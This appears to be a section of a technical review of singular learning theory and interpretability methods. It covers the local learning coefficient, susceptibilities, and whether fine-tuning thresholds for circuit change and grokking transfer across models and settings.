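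It isn't obvious what counts as an example either. A dataset of 54,500 tokens has about 1,090 examples if each 50-token sequence counts as one, and 54,500 if every token is independent. Tokens in the same sentence are far from independent, so the true figure lies between the two.

The formula also leaves out a constant that depends on how much probability each region had before training. If this constant favored the old circuit by 100, the threshold in the example would rise from 54,500 to about 65,500. A pretrained starting point probably favors nearby solutions, but nobody knows by how much.

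The largest gap is between Bayesian inference and gradient descent. Inference compares all regions of parameter space at once, while gradient descent has to travel from one to another and can get stuck. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) rely on gradient descent finding the solutions that Bayesian inference favors, which they describe as a hypothesis with some theoretical and experimental support.

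Wang and Murfet's own experiment adds to that support. They trained transformers to classify strings of brackets, using data that two algorithms fit perfectly. One checks that the brackets nest properly, and the other checks only that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. They then reweighted the training strings in a way that the theory predicted would raise the LLC of one solution relative to the other, and the share of trained models using each algorithm shifted. So the LLC influences which solution gradient descent finds, at least when small networks train from scratch, but the experiment does not show how to convert a number of examples into a number of updates.

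### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tested whether the LLC tracks changes inside a language model. They trained a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters and no MLPs on ordinary text, estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, and smoothed the resulting curve. Wherever the curve was briefly flat, they marked the end of a stage. This divided training into five stages:

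1. The model learned which token tends to follow which.
2. It learned common longer phrases.
3. Heads that attend to the previous token formed.
4. Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, formed, and the model began to learn from its context.
5. The model converged.

Runs with different random seeds gave similar stages. In a second model, which learned regression, simpler measures of the loss's curvature didn't reveal the same stage boundaries.

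The researchers chose the boundaries from the LLC alone, then looked for changes in the model that matched each stage. With enough measures, one could find a match for almost any division of training, which weakens the evidence. The third and fourth stages are the most convincing, because earlier work had shown that previous-token and induction heads form in that order in such models. Only those stages involve a known circuit, and in both cases the circuit was forming for the first time.

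### Following single heads and single tokens

A coefficient for the whole model can't show where a change happened. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) addressed this in the same small model. Its weight-refined LLC varies the weights of one head and freezes the rest. Its data-refined LLC measures the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as code. The two can be combined to measure how much one head matters for one kind of text.

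When an algorithm sorted the heads by the shape of their LLC curves during training, the groups matched the heads' functions. The final values were low for induction heads and high for heads that had memorized many common phrases. The two induction heads had nearly equal LLCs on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on code. Disabling that head did the most damage to predictions involving punctuation and special characters, so the refined LLC had detected a real specialization.

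Their most relevant result for reorganization concerns heads that changed function. The researchers measured each head's coefficient on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can predict only simple phrases. Some heads helped to predict such phrases at update 8,500 but had become previous-token or induction heads by the end of training. Their coefficients on the simple text fell relative to their coefficients on ordinary text. A coefficient that falls on the old task but stays steady on the new one is thus a plausible sign that a head has changed function. The sign is ambiguous, though, because first-layer heads that kept predicting phrases showed the same fall. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues took that fall as evidence that these heads had begun to work with second-layer heads on longer phrases.

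They also admit that they can't check whether a checkpoint is at a minimum or whether the estimated values are accurate. They trust the ranking of the heads more than the values themselves.

Susceptibilities go down to single tokens. *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced them for small language models. Researchers sample weights near the checkpoint as before. For each sample, they record how much changing a single head raises the overall loss, and how much the loss on one particular token rises. The susceptibility is the negative of the covariance between the two:

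$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}\left[\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy} - L\right]$$

Here $\phi_C$ is the rise in overall loss from varying head $C$ alone, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on token $y$ after context $x$, and $L$ is the overall loss. A negative value means changes to the head that raise the overall loss also make this token less likely, so the head was supporting that prediction, while a positive value means the head was working against it.

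Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, computed susceptibilities for every head at updates 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900. At update 900, different kinds of token had similar patterns across the heads. By the end, repeated phrases had separated from the rest as the induction circuit formed. A group of space and newline tokens had also separated, which led the researchers to a previously unnoticed structure for counting spaces. Four runs with different seeds gave similar pictures. A single pattern shared by all heads accounted for 99% of the variation at update 900 and 95% at the end, so the differences between heads, which would reveal a change of circuit, are in the remaining 1 to 5%.

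### A test against a known circuit

All of these models were tiny, and *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) describes the earlier work on susceptibilities as limited to very small language models. Ji and colleagues ran the most demanding test so far, using all 154 public pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-1B and the task of closing nested brackets. They first used interventions to find a circuit of 26 heads and MLPs, then measured the geometry around each of the model's 144 components.

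At the final checkpoint, ranking the components by their LLC estimates gave much the same order as ranking them by the effect of disabling them, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On natural text containing brackets, the correlation fell to 0.16. The researchers had identified the circuit only on artificial strings, so the test on natural text may be partly unfair.

The results over time are less encouraging. Between neighboring checkpoints, changes in a component's average curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the damage from disabling that component. The median was 0.50 when the damage came from disabling a typical component instead, so most of the agreement came from a trend that the whole model shared.

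Ji and colleagues also computed a version of the estimate that counts the directions whose curvature exceeds a cut-off, which is closer to what the LLC is meant to measure. Changes in this count correlated at 0.47 with changes in causal effect for components outside the circuit, but at only 0.09 for components inside it. They explain that the circuit's components grew stronger along directions that were already constrained. This is amplification, which should not change the count. The count also kept growing as they lowered the cut-off, and no cut-off was a natural choice, so a component in a large model may have no single coefficient to compare across studies.

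Ji and colleagues found that a much simpler measurement did better than the LLC. They scaled a component's output slightly up and down and recorded how sharply the predictions changed. This sensitivity had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.98 with the damage from disabling the component. When researchers already know which components to watch, the LLC is therefore a poor substitute for intervening on them.

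### What stands in the way with fine-tuned models

No published study seems to have tracked the LLC, or susceptibilities, through the checkpoints of a fine-tuning run. The closest is *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), which fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B Instruct to score answers, using 74,508 pairs of better and worse answers. The model learned to favor long, heavily formatted answers. The researchers estimated how each pair affected this preference, reweighted the pairs accordingly, and trained again. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on test questions where the worse answer looked more polished, and fell by 14.0 points where the better one did.

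This study shows that sampling around a fine-tuned model with 9 billion parameters is practical. But it sampled around one finished model and measured how the model's benchmark scores responded, not how its heads did, so the result provides no evidence about circuits.

Five problems stand between these methods and a detector for fine-tuning.

The LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12(u - b)^2$ and the checkpoint is at $u = 0$, a distance $b$ from the minimum. With almost no spring pulling samples back to the checkpoint, the estimate is $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12 n\beta b^2$. For $n\beta = 30$ and $b = 0.5$, the estimate is −3.25, but the true value is 1/2. Early fine-tuning checkpoints are the furthest from a minimum, and that is when the measured edges change most. Ji and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the loss with the difference between the checkpoint's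 predictions and those of the model after its weights are perturbed, which makes every checkpoint an exact minimum. But the coefficient then no longer reflects how well the model fits the data, so the free energy argument doesn't apply to it. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) instead treats every point on the training path as its own small Bayesian model.

LoRA's update is the product $BA$ of two small matrices. In the smallest case, $A$ and $B$ are single numbers, and if the best update is zero, the loss is $(ba)^2$, which is zero along a cross and has $\lambda = 1/2$. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ferry, Monod and Yano, 2026) treats the network as linear near its pretrained weights and shows that for larger matrices the coefficient also depends on the frozen network. Directions of the update that the other layers can't pass on to the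 output add no complexity. An adapter's coefficient therefore measures how complex the update is, not how much the circuit changed. Researchers could merge the adapter into the weights and then vary each head's full weights, but the model wouldn't be at a minimum with respect to those weights, because training never adjusted them freely.

**Calibration.** *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) used step sizes from 0.0005 to 0.003, spring strengths of 1 or 5, and 400 to 2,000 steps across its experiments. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), settings fixed on one network didn't transfer to another, where they gave an estimate of 157 ± 57, and the estimate for one inactive unit was negative. *From Global to Local* (2025) warns that plain SGLD can produce plausible but wrong values with no sign of a problem. A variant that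 adapts the step size to each weight was steadier, and its failures were visible. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that standard settings moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. With a spring strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the spring.

In *From Global to Local*, computing one head's learning coefficient curve over training took about 15 minutes on a specialized AI chip. At that rate, the 144 heads of GPT-2 small would take 36 hours for one setting and one kind of text, without repeats. The methods also work on larger models. Ji and colleagues measured every component of Pythia-1B at every checkpoint, and they report that *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) covers Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

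Short fine-tuning moves the weights very little, and one circuit accounts for a small part of a model's complexity, so noise in the LLC estimate can hide a change in that circuit. As a hypothetical example, if a model's estimated LLC is 1,000 and repeated estimates differ by 3%, a change of 10 in one circuit is smaller than the spread of 30 between estimates. Refined coefficients should help, but measuring single heads can miss backup heads.

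### A trial on the name-picking model

Researchers can best test the detector on a model whose changes they already understand. Chhabra and colleagues' GPT-2 small runs supply two of the three cases needed: amplification in the clean 100-epoch run, and changed functions in the run on sentences that end with the repeated name. A third run on unrelated text, such as children's stories, would show how much the coefficients drift when training doesn't target the circuit directly.

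At each checkpoint, researchers would estimate the weight-refined LLC of the 26 circuit heads and of 26 other heads chosen at random. They would use the model's own predictions as the reference, keep the sampler's settings fixed, and check that the samples barely change those predictions. They would measure each head on name-picking sentences and on ordinary text, and repeat every estimate at least five times. They would also vary the name movers and their backups together.

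Before each measurement, they need to divide the tuned model's logits by a constant so that its average logit difference has the same size as the original model's. Otherwise, the model's growing confidence could change every coefficient. The constant would be about 7.5 after 100 clean epochs and about 3.1 after training on the repeated name, which reversed the sign of the difference.

If the method works, the circuit heads' coefficients on name-picking should change no more in the clean run than in the run on unrelated text. The S-inhibition heads lost their effect in the run on the repeated name, so their coefficients should fall towards zero there.

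The name movers, which switched names in that run, are the harder case. A head that promotes the wrong name may need its weights set just as precisely as before, so its LLC could stay the same even though its function has reversed. Susceptibilities could detect the reversal because they have a sign. For a name mover and the repeated name as the next token, the susceptibility should go from positive to negative. If it does and the LLC doesn't change, susceptibilities are the better detector. The next run to try them on would then be the arithmetic one, where nobody yet knows whether the changing edges reflect a change in function.

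## Whether a threshold found in one setting holds in another

Researchers who want to observe a circuit changing need to know roughly when in a run to look, and developers need to know how long they can train before anything changes. Published turning points range from 10 updates to a million, so a figure from one experiment is useful in another setting only if it can be converted to that setting.

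The last column of the table shows how well the experiment located each point. "Bracketed" means the researchers measured before and after the change. "First check" means the change had already happened, or was at its fastest, at the first measurement. "Last check" means the run ended without a turning point. Many update counts are estimates from batch sizes, and a dash means the figure is unknown or doesn't apply. The last four rows are for networks that started from random weights.

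| Study | Model and task | Unique examples | Epochs | Updates | Learning rate | What changed | Located by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chhabra and colleagues | GPT-2 small, name-picking | 6,360 | 100 | 63,600 | 0.00001 | Original circuit still sufficient | Last check |
| Wang, Hu and colleagues | Pythia-1.4B, arithmetic | 1,600–4,000 | Under 1 | 10–50 | 0.0003 | Edges change fastest | First check |
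| Ou and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, biographies | 133,408 | 7 | 550 | 0.00004–0.001 | Circuit change slows | Bracketed |
| Ou and colleagues | GPT-2 Medium, biographies | 133,408 | 4 | 625 | 0.00004–0.001 | Circuit change slows | Bracketed |
| Ou and colleagues | TinyLlama, biographies | 133,408 | 1 | Up to 310 | 0.00004–0.001 | Circuit change slows | First check |
| Ou and colleagues | Phi-1.5, biographies | 133,408 | 1 | Up to 625 | 0.00004–0.001 | Circuit change slows | First check |
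| Yao and colleagues | GPT-2 Large, renamed concepts | 92,250 | 1.5, then 5 | 1,100, then 3,600 | 0.00005 | Circuit change slows, then settles | Bracketed |
| Mousavi and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, Wikipedia | 9,171 | 1 | At least 4,600 | 0.0001 | Most original edges replaced | First check |
| Mousavi and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, main pages only | 100 | 3–5 | – | – | Recall peaks, then falls | Bracketed |
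| Jain and colleagues | Small grammar model, counting | – | – | 1,000–10,000 | 0.0001 | Accuracy on old task collapses | Bracketed |
| *Many Biases, One Circuit* | Llama-3.1-8B, assistant examples | 200 | 2 | 50 | – | Model follows wrong hints | Last check |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o, news questions | 50 | 1–10 | 50–500 | – | Answers memorized | Bracketed |
| Wang, Yang and colleagues | Qwen (1.5 billion), one geometry problem | 1 | – | 16,000 | – | Test scores still higher than before | Last check |
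| Kopiczko and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 6,400 | 8 | 51,200 | 0.00003 | Test accuracy peaks | Bracketed |
| Kopiczko and colleagues | Olmo3-7B, reasoning | 3,200 | 16 | 51,200 | 0.00002 | Test accuracy levels off | Bracketed |
| O'Neill and colleagues | Two 8-billion models, customer tasks | 5,000 | 2 | Up to 1,250 | 0.001 (LoRA) or 0.00003 | Held-out loss lowest | Bracketed |
| *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* | Five small models, near-synonyms | 10 | 4 | 40 | 0.0002 | Right word overtakes its rival | Bracketed |
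| Power and colleagues | Small transformer, division | 4,660 | 11,000–110,000 | 100,000–1,000,000 | – | Network generalizes | Bracketed |
| Nanda and colleagues | Small transformer, addition | 3,830 | 9,400–14,000 | 9,400–14,000 | 0.001 | General method takes over | Bracketed |
| He and colleagues | Small transformer, combining facts | 40,000 facts | – | 100,000–1,000,000 | – | Isolated facts become usable | Bracketed |
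| Muckatira and colleagues | 60-million-parameter model, grammar | Web text | – | 100–900 after exposed pairs | – | Held-out pairs catch up | Bracketed |

The table leaves out Varma and colleagues' critical dataset size because it is a number of examples, not a point in training. It also leaves out the drop in necessity at the end of OLMo's pretraining, when the data and the learning rate changed together.

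Only three of the bracketed points concern circuits in a pretrained model, and all three come from GPT-2-family models learning new facts. The other bracketed points for pretrained models describe only behavior.

Thresholds look most consistent when measured in epochs. Most of the bracketed points in pretrained models fall between epochs 1 and 16, while the update counts differ more than a thousandfold. Much of this consistency comes from how researchers plan experiments. Those who train for ten epochs and save one checkpoint per epoch can only find a turning point between epochs 1 and 10.

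### Forty updates on ten sentences

The smallest bracketed threshold in the table comes from *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. The researchers chose ten sentence openings for which the right next word has a close rival, to find out when the right word overtakes the rival. After "She watched thirty years of hard work reduced to", for example, the right word is "ashes" and the rival is "rubble".

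Every word has an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar words in similar directions. The researchers gave each of the two words credit for its own probability and partial credit for the probability of similar words. Their measure is the difference between the two credits:

$$\Phi = \sum_i p_i\left(G_{ig}^2 - G_{ic}^2\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of word $i$, $G_{ig}$ is its similarity to the right word, and $G_{ic}$ is its similarity to the rival. A positive $\Phi$ means the right word is ahead. Suppose the right word has a probability of 0.5, the rival has 0.3, and other words don't matter. If the similarity between the two is 0.6, $\Phi$ is $0.2 \times (1 - 0.36)$, or 0.13. If the similarity is 0.85, $\Phi$ is 0.06.

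With LoRA at a learning rate of 0.0002, $\Phi$ stayed negative through epoch 4 and then became positive in all five models. At 0.00005, it stayed negative for all ten epochs. Each update used one sentence, so the sign changed after about 40 updates, and the slower run ended at 100. If the change depends on how far the weights can move, the slower run needed four times as many updates, or about 160. It ended too early to show that $\Phi$ never becomes positive at that rate.

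The boundary at epoch 4 is also an average. In the 360-million-parameter model SmolLM, one sentence reached its final ranking in epoch 1 and another in epoch 7, with the same learning rate and training set. The test used only ten sentences, all chosen for their difficulty, so a different selection could easily move the average. The same ten sentences were also the training set, so the experiment measures how quickly a model memorizes ten answers, not when it learns to choose between near-synonyms in new sentences.

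When the researchers trained all the weights, some of the changes were very sharp. For "longing" and its rival "yearning", $\Phi$ rose by 0.69 in a single update. The researchers call such jumps phantoms, because the embeddings barely moved and the gap between the two words' scores grew by only 0.009. They attribute the jump to the softmax, the last step, which turns scores into probabilities.

The size of the jump weakens that argument. The probability of "longing" went from about 0.5 to 0.95 in that update, which requires its log-odds to rise by about 2.9, and a gap that grew by 0.009 can't account for that. The researchers computed the gap from embeddings scaled to equal length, but the model's scores also depend on the lengths. They ruled out a shift in the embeddings as the cause, because some models also jumped under LoRA, which kept the embeddings frozen. They didn't look at heads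 or MLPs, so the experiment is not evidence for or against a sudden change in a circuit.

The same paper also tested whether a threshold transfers. It defined the threshold as the lowest learning rate at which the right word overtakes the other within the training budget, multiplied by the similarity of the two words. For LoRA, this threshold was 19 times higher in distilgpt2 than in Pythia-410M. Within one model, the LoRA threshold was 6 to 49 times higher than the threshold for training all the weights. The paper then predicted a LoRA threshold of 0.0000571 for GPT-Neo-125M, a model that had not been used to build the method. The measured value was 0.0000583, an error of 2.1%.

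The prediction used 1.70, the average of a ratio measured in three similar models. The individual ratios were 0.90, 1.37 and 2.83, and using each alone would have given predictions 85% too high, 22% too high and 41% too low. Averaging the three models' thresholds instead would have given an error of 9%. Because the ratios varied so widely, luck played a considerable part in the accuracy of this one prediction.

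### Modular addition at very different speeds

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, give a formula for how long a network takes to generalize after it has memorized its training set. The formula holds up to a constant factor:

$$T_{\text{gen}} - T_{\text{mem}} \approx \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_{\text{gen}}}$$

$V_{\text{mem}}$ is the sum of the squared weights once the network has memorized, $V_{\text{gen}}$ is the same sum after it generalizes, and $\gamma$ is the fraction by which training shrinks that sum at each update. The delay is the time weight decay takes to shrink the memorizing solution's larger weights.

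In Truong and colleagues' networks for addition modulo 97, the sum of squared weights fell from 4,297 to 307, a factor of 14, whose natural logarithm is 2.64. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, each update shrinks every weight by 0.1% and the sum of squares by 0.2%, so the predicted delay is 2.64/0.002, or 1,320 updates. The average delay was 950 updates. Truong and colleagues publish a prediction of 1,322, but they describe using a rate of about 0.00145, fitted to their runs, which would give about 1,820.

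Across seven moduli from 53 to 127, the predicted delay fell from 1,679 to 1,004, while the measured delay fell from 2,086 to 585. In 60 runs with fixed settings, a forecast based on the network's state soon after memorization was off by 35% on average and too long in 57 runs. The forecast is accurate enough to plan a run when the settings match.

The formula does worse when the settings change. It implies that cutting the learning rate by a factor of 20 should multiply the delay by 20 if the weights have to shrink by as much as before. When Truong and colleagues made that cut, from 0.002 to 0.0001, the time to generalize rose by a factor of about 120, from 840 updates to about 100,000. At a weight decay of 0.01, no network generalized in 15,000 updates, and they treat this as a separate regime without grokking. But the runs may only have been too short, because their formula would give a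 delay of about 130,000 updates at that setting if the weights had to shrink by the same factor of 14.

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) varied the optimizer, weight decay and depth on the same addition task. An MLP trained with stochastic gradient descent and momentum generalized fastest at a weight decay of 0.001 and couldn't memorize the training data at 0.002. A transformer trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately, did best at 5, which is 5,000 times as high. A weight-decay threshold therefore means little unless the optimizer is specified.

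Whether four-layer MLP networks succeeded also depended on settings other than depth. With 256 units per layer and a weight decay of 0.002, they failed in all five runs, while two-layer networks succeeded in four out of five. With 512 units per layer, a higher learning rate and a weight decay of 0.0005, four-layer networks succeeded in all five runs.

Three groups have trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition with AdamW, a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, so their results can be compared directly.

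| Study | Modulus | Share of pairs used for training | Pairs per update | Updates to generalize | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | 97 | 50% | 512 | 1,686 | 184 |
| Truong and colleagues | 113 | 50% | 512 | 1,607 | 129 |
| Nanda and colleagues | 113 | 30% | All 3,830 | About 14,000 | About 14,000 |
| Manir and Rupa | 97 | 20% | All 1,882 | 54,000 | 54,000 |

For the same modulus, the slowest networks took about 30 times as many updates to generalize as the fastest, and nearly 300 times as many epochs. Their smaller training sets probably explain much of this, since Power and colleagues found that removing examples sharply increases the training needed to generalize. The last group's networks were also four times as wide as the first group's. If a threshold can differ this much between similar networks on one task, there is little reason to expect it to carry over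 to a pretrained language model.

If the weights in Chhabra and colleagues' name-picking run had to shrink by the same factor of 14, the formula would give about 1.3 million updates, or 2,100 epochs. But nothing suggests that a pretrained model's weights need to shrink by that factor, or at all. For the reasoning runs that Kopiczko and colleagues trained without weight decay, the formula gives no finite time.

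In Manir and Rupa's five networks with 512 units per layer, the delay before generalization ranged from 12,000 to 180,000 updates, but the typical size of a weight at the moment of generalization varied much less, from 0.016 to 0.025. In a network with 256 units, the typical weight size was 0.07. This looks like a threshold in weight size, but each network was run only once. The weights also shrink quickly early on and then stay near a floor, so generalization at almost any later time would happen at about the same weight size.

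### Facts the model half knows

Examples in the same dataset can also have very different turning points. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) measured how long a model took to learn 800 codes from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard list of the signs of disease. For example, the code for ataxia, or poor coordination, is HP:0001251. They fine-tuned an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA at a learning rate of 0.00001. With five phrasings of each question and batches of 32, an epoch was 125 updates. They tested the model on every code after each of 20 epochs.

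Before training, they sampled 50 answers from the model for each code and counted the code as latent knowledge if at least one answer was right. Latent codes took 2.9 epochs to learn on average (about 360 updates), while unknown codes took 11.4 (about 1,400 updates). Codes the model got right in at least 10% of samples took only 1.0 epoch. The real gap between latent and unknown codes is wider, because about 30% of the unknown codes were still unlearned when training stopped.

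So a dataset's average threshold depends on what share of its codes were half known. If a tenth were, these averages would give a mean learning time of 10.6 epochs, and if nine-tenths were, it would be 3.8. Two datasets with the same size, format and learning rate could therefore differ almost threefold in mean learning time, and a researcher who reports only the average wouldn't know why.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also trained the model on 400 codes for gene functions and tested it on 400 others. The model learned to answer 22 of the 379 unseen codes it had first got wrong, mostly ones it partly knew. It had 43 codes right before fine-tuning but got 24 of them wrong at some point, and those missing from the training set were far more likely to be forgotten. Partial knowledge sped up learning but didn't protect codes the model already had right.

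The study measured only the model's answers, not its circuits. Still, the half-known codes resemble name-picking in GPT-2 small, where training amplified what was already there, and the unknown codes resemble the arithmetic Pythia mostly got wrong. Extracting a separate circuit for each group of codes at each epoch would show whether the slow group also needs more new edges.

### The same order in different architectures

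A threshold might also shift with the type of model. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared more than 1,400 pretraining checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models included transformers as well as Mamba and RWKV models, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of using a transformer's attention.

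The same phases appeared in the same order in every setting. Early in training, a model's predictions reflected how common each word is. Later they reflected how often each word follows the previous one, and then the statistics of phrases of up to five words. Larger models moved further away from simple word counts.

To compare timing, Michaelov and colleagues trained 18 models, six of each of three types, on the same text in the same order for 4,000 updates. From update 80 onwards, the word probabilities from any two models had a correlation of at least 0.93, even across types. So when the data and batch size were the same, the number of updates predicted behavior well for all three types.

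This is the best evidence that any measure of training progress carries over between architectures, but it comes from models pretrained from random weights under matched conditions. Any two competent models also assign high probability to common words, which raises the correlation whatever else they have learned. The phases describe changes in behavior, so they don't show when circuits change.

### Which unit to trust

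The number of epochs predicts memorization well, but the number of updates better predicts changes to circuits, as the reasoning and biography runs showed. Counting updates isn't enough, though, because a higher learning rate changes the weights more per update. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates corrects for this in some cases. In Jain and colleagues' counting model, the old ability survived at a product of 0.1 and mostly disappeared at 1.0. The name-picking circuit was still sufficient at 0.64. But the product fails in the addition networks, where the value at which they generalized rose from 1.7 to 10 as the learning rate fell. It also isn't comparable between LoRA and training all the weights. The distance between the starting and current weights might be a better measure, and it is easy to compute from saved checkpoints.

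Token accuracy accounts for the learning rate and the difficulty of the examples, since both affect how fast the model fits its data. It is therefore the most promising guide to when the early changes in a circuit slow down, if those changes last as long as the model is still learning. It isn't exact even for test scores, as the Qwen3-4B runs showed. It also can't time a late replacement of the circuit, because it would already be close to 100% before the replacement began. No other unit has any support for timing a late replacement either, since nobody has observed one in a pretrained model.

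### A transfer test that could fail

A fair test would fit each unit on one run and use it to predict the turning point of another before running it. Suppose Pythia-1.4B trains on 4,000 arithmetic problems with 32 problems per update and a constant learning rate of 0.0003. Suppose also its rate of edge replacement falls to the noise floor at update 250, when its token accuracy is 90%. The next run uses 16,000 problems and a learning rate of 0.0001.

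| Unit | Turning point in the first run | Predicted update in the new run |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 2 | 1,000 |
| Updates | 250 | 250 |
| Learning rate × updates | 0.075 | 750 |
| Token accuracy | 90% | Whenever accuracy reaches 90% |

The predictions are far enough apart that checkpoints every 25 updates can distinguish them. The researchers would then change the batch size, the task and finally the model, with at least five runs for each setting. Before these runs, they should publish the predictions and a margin for success, such as 25%. They should also score a naive guess, the average turning point of all earlier runs, because a unit is useful only if it predicts better than that average. Arithmetic in a second model family is the hardest and most useful test.

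Token accuracy needs a different check because it can't predict when the turning point will come. The researchers would measure the gap between when accuracy reaches 90% and when edge replacement reaches the noise floor. If that gap is as large as the other units' prediction errors, token accuracy is no better than they are. If no unit predicts the turning point accurately, developers will have to find it again for each new model and dataset.
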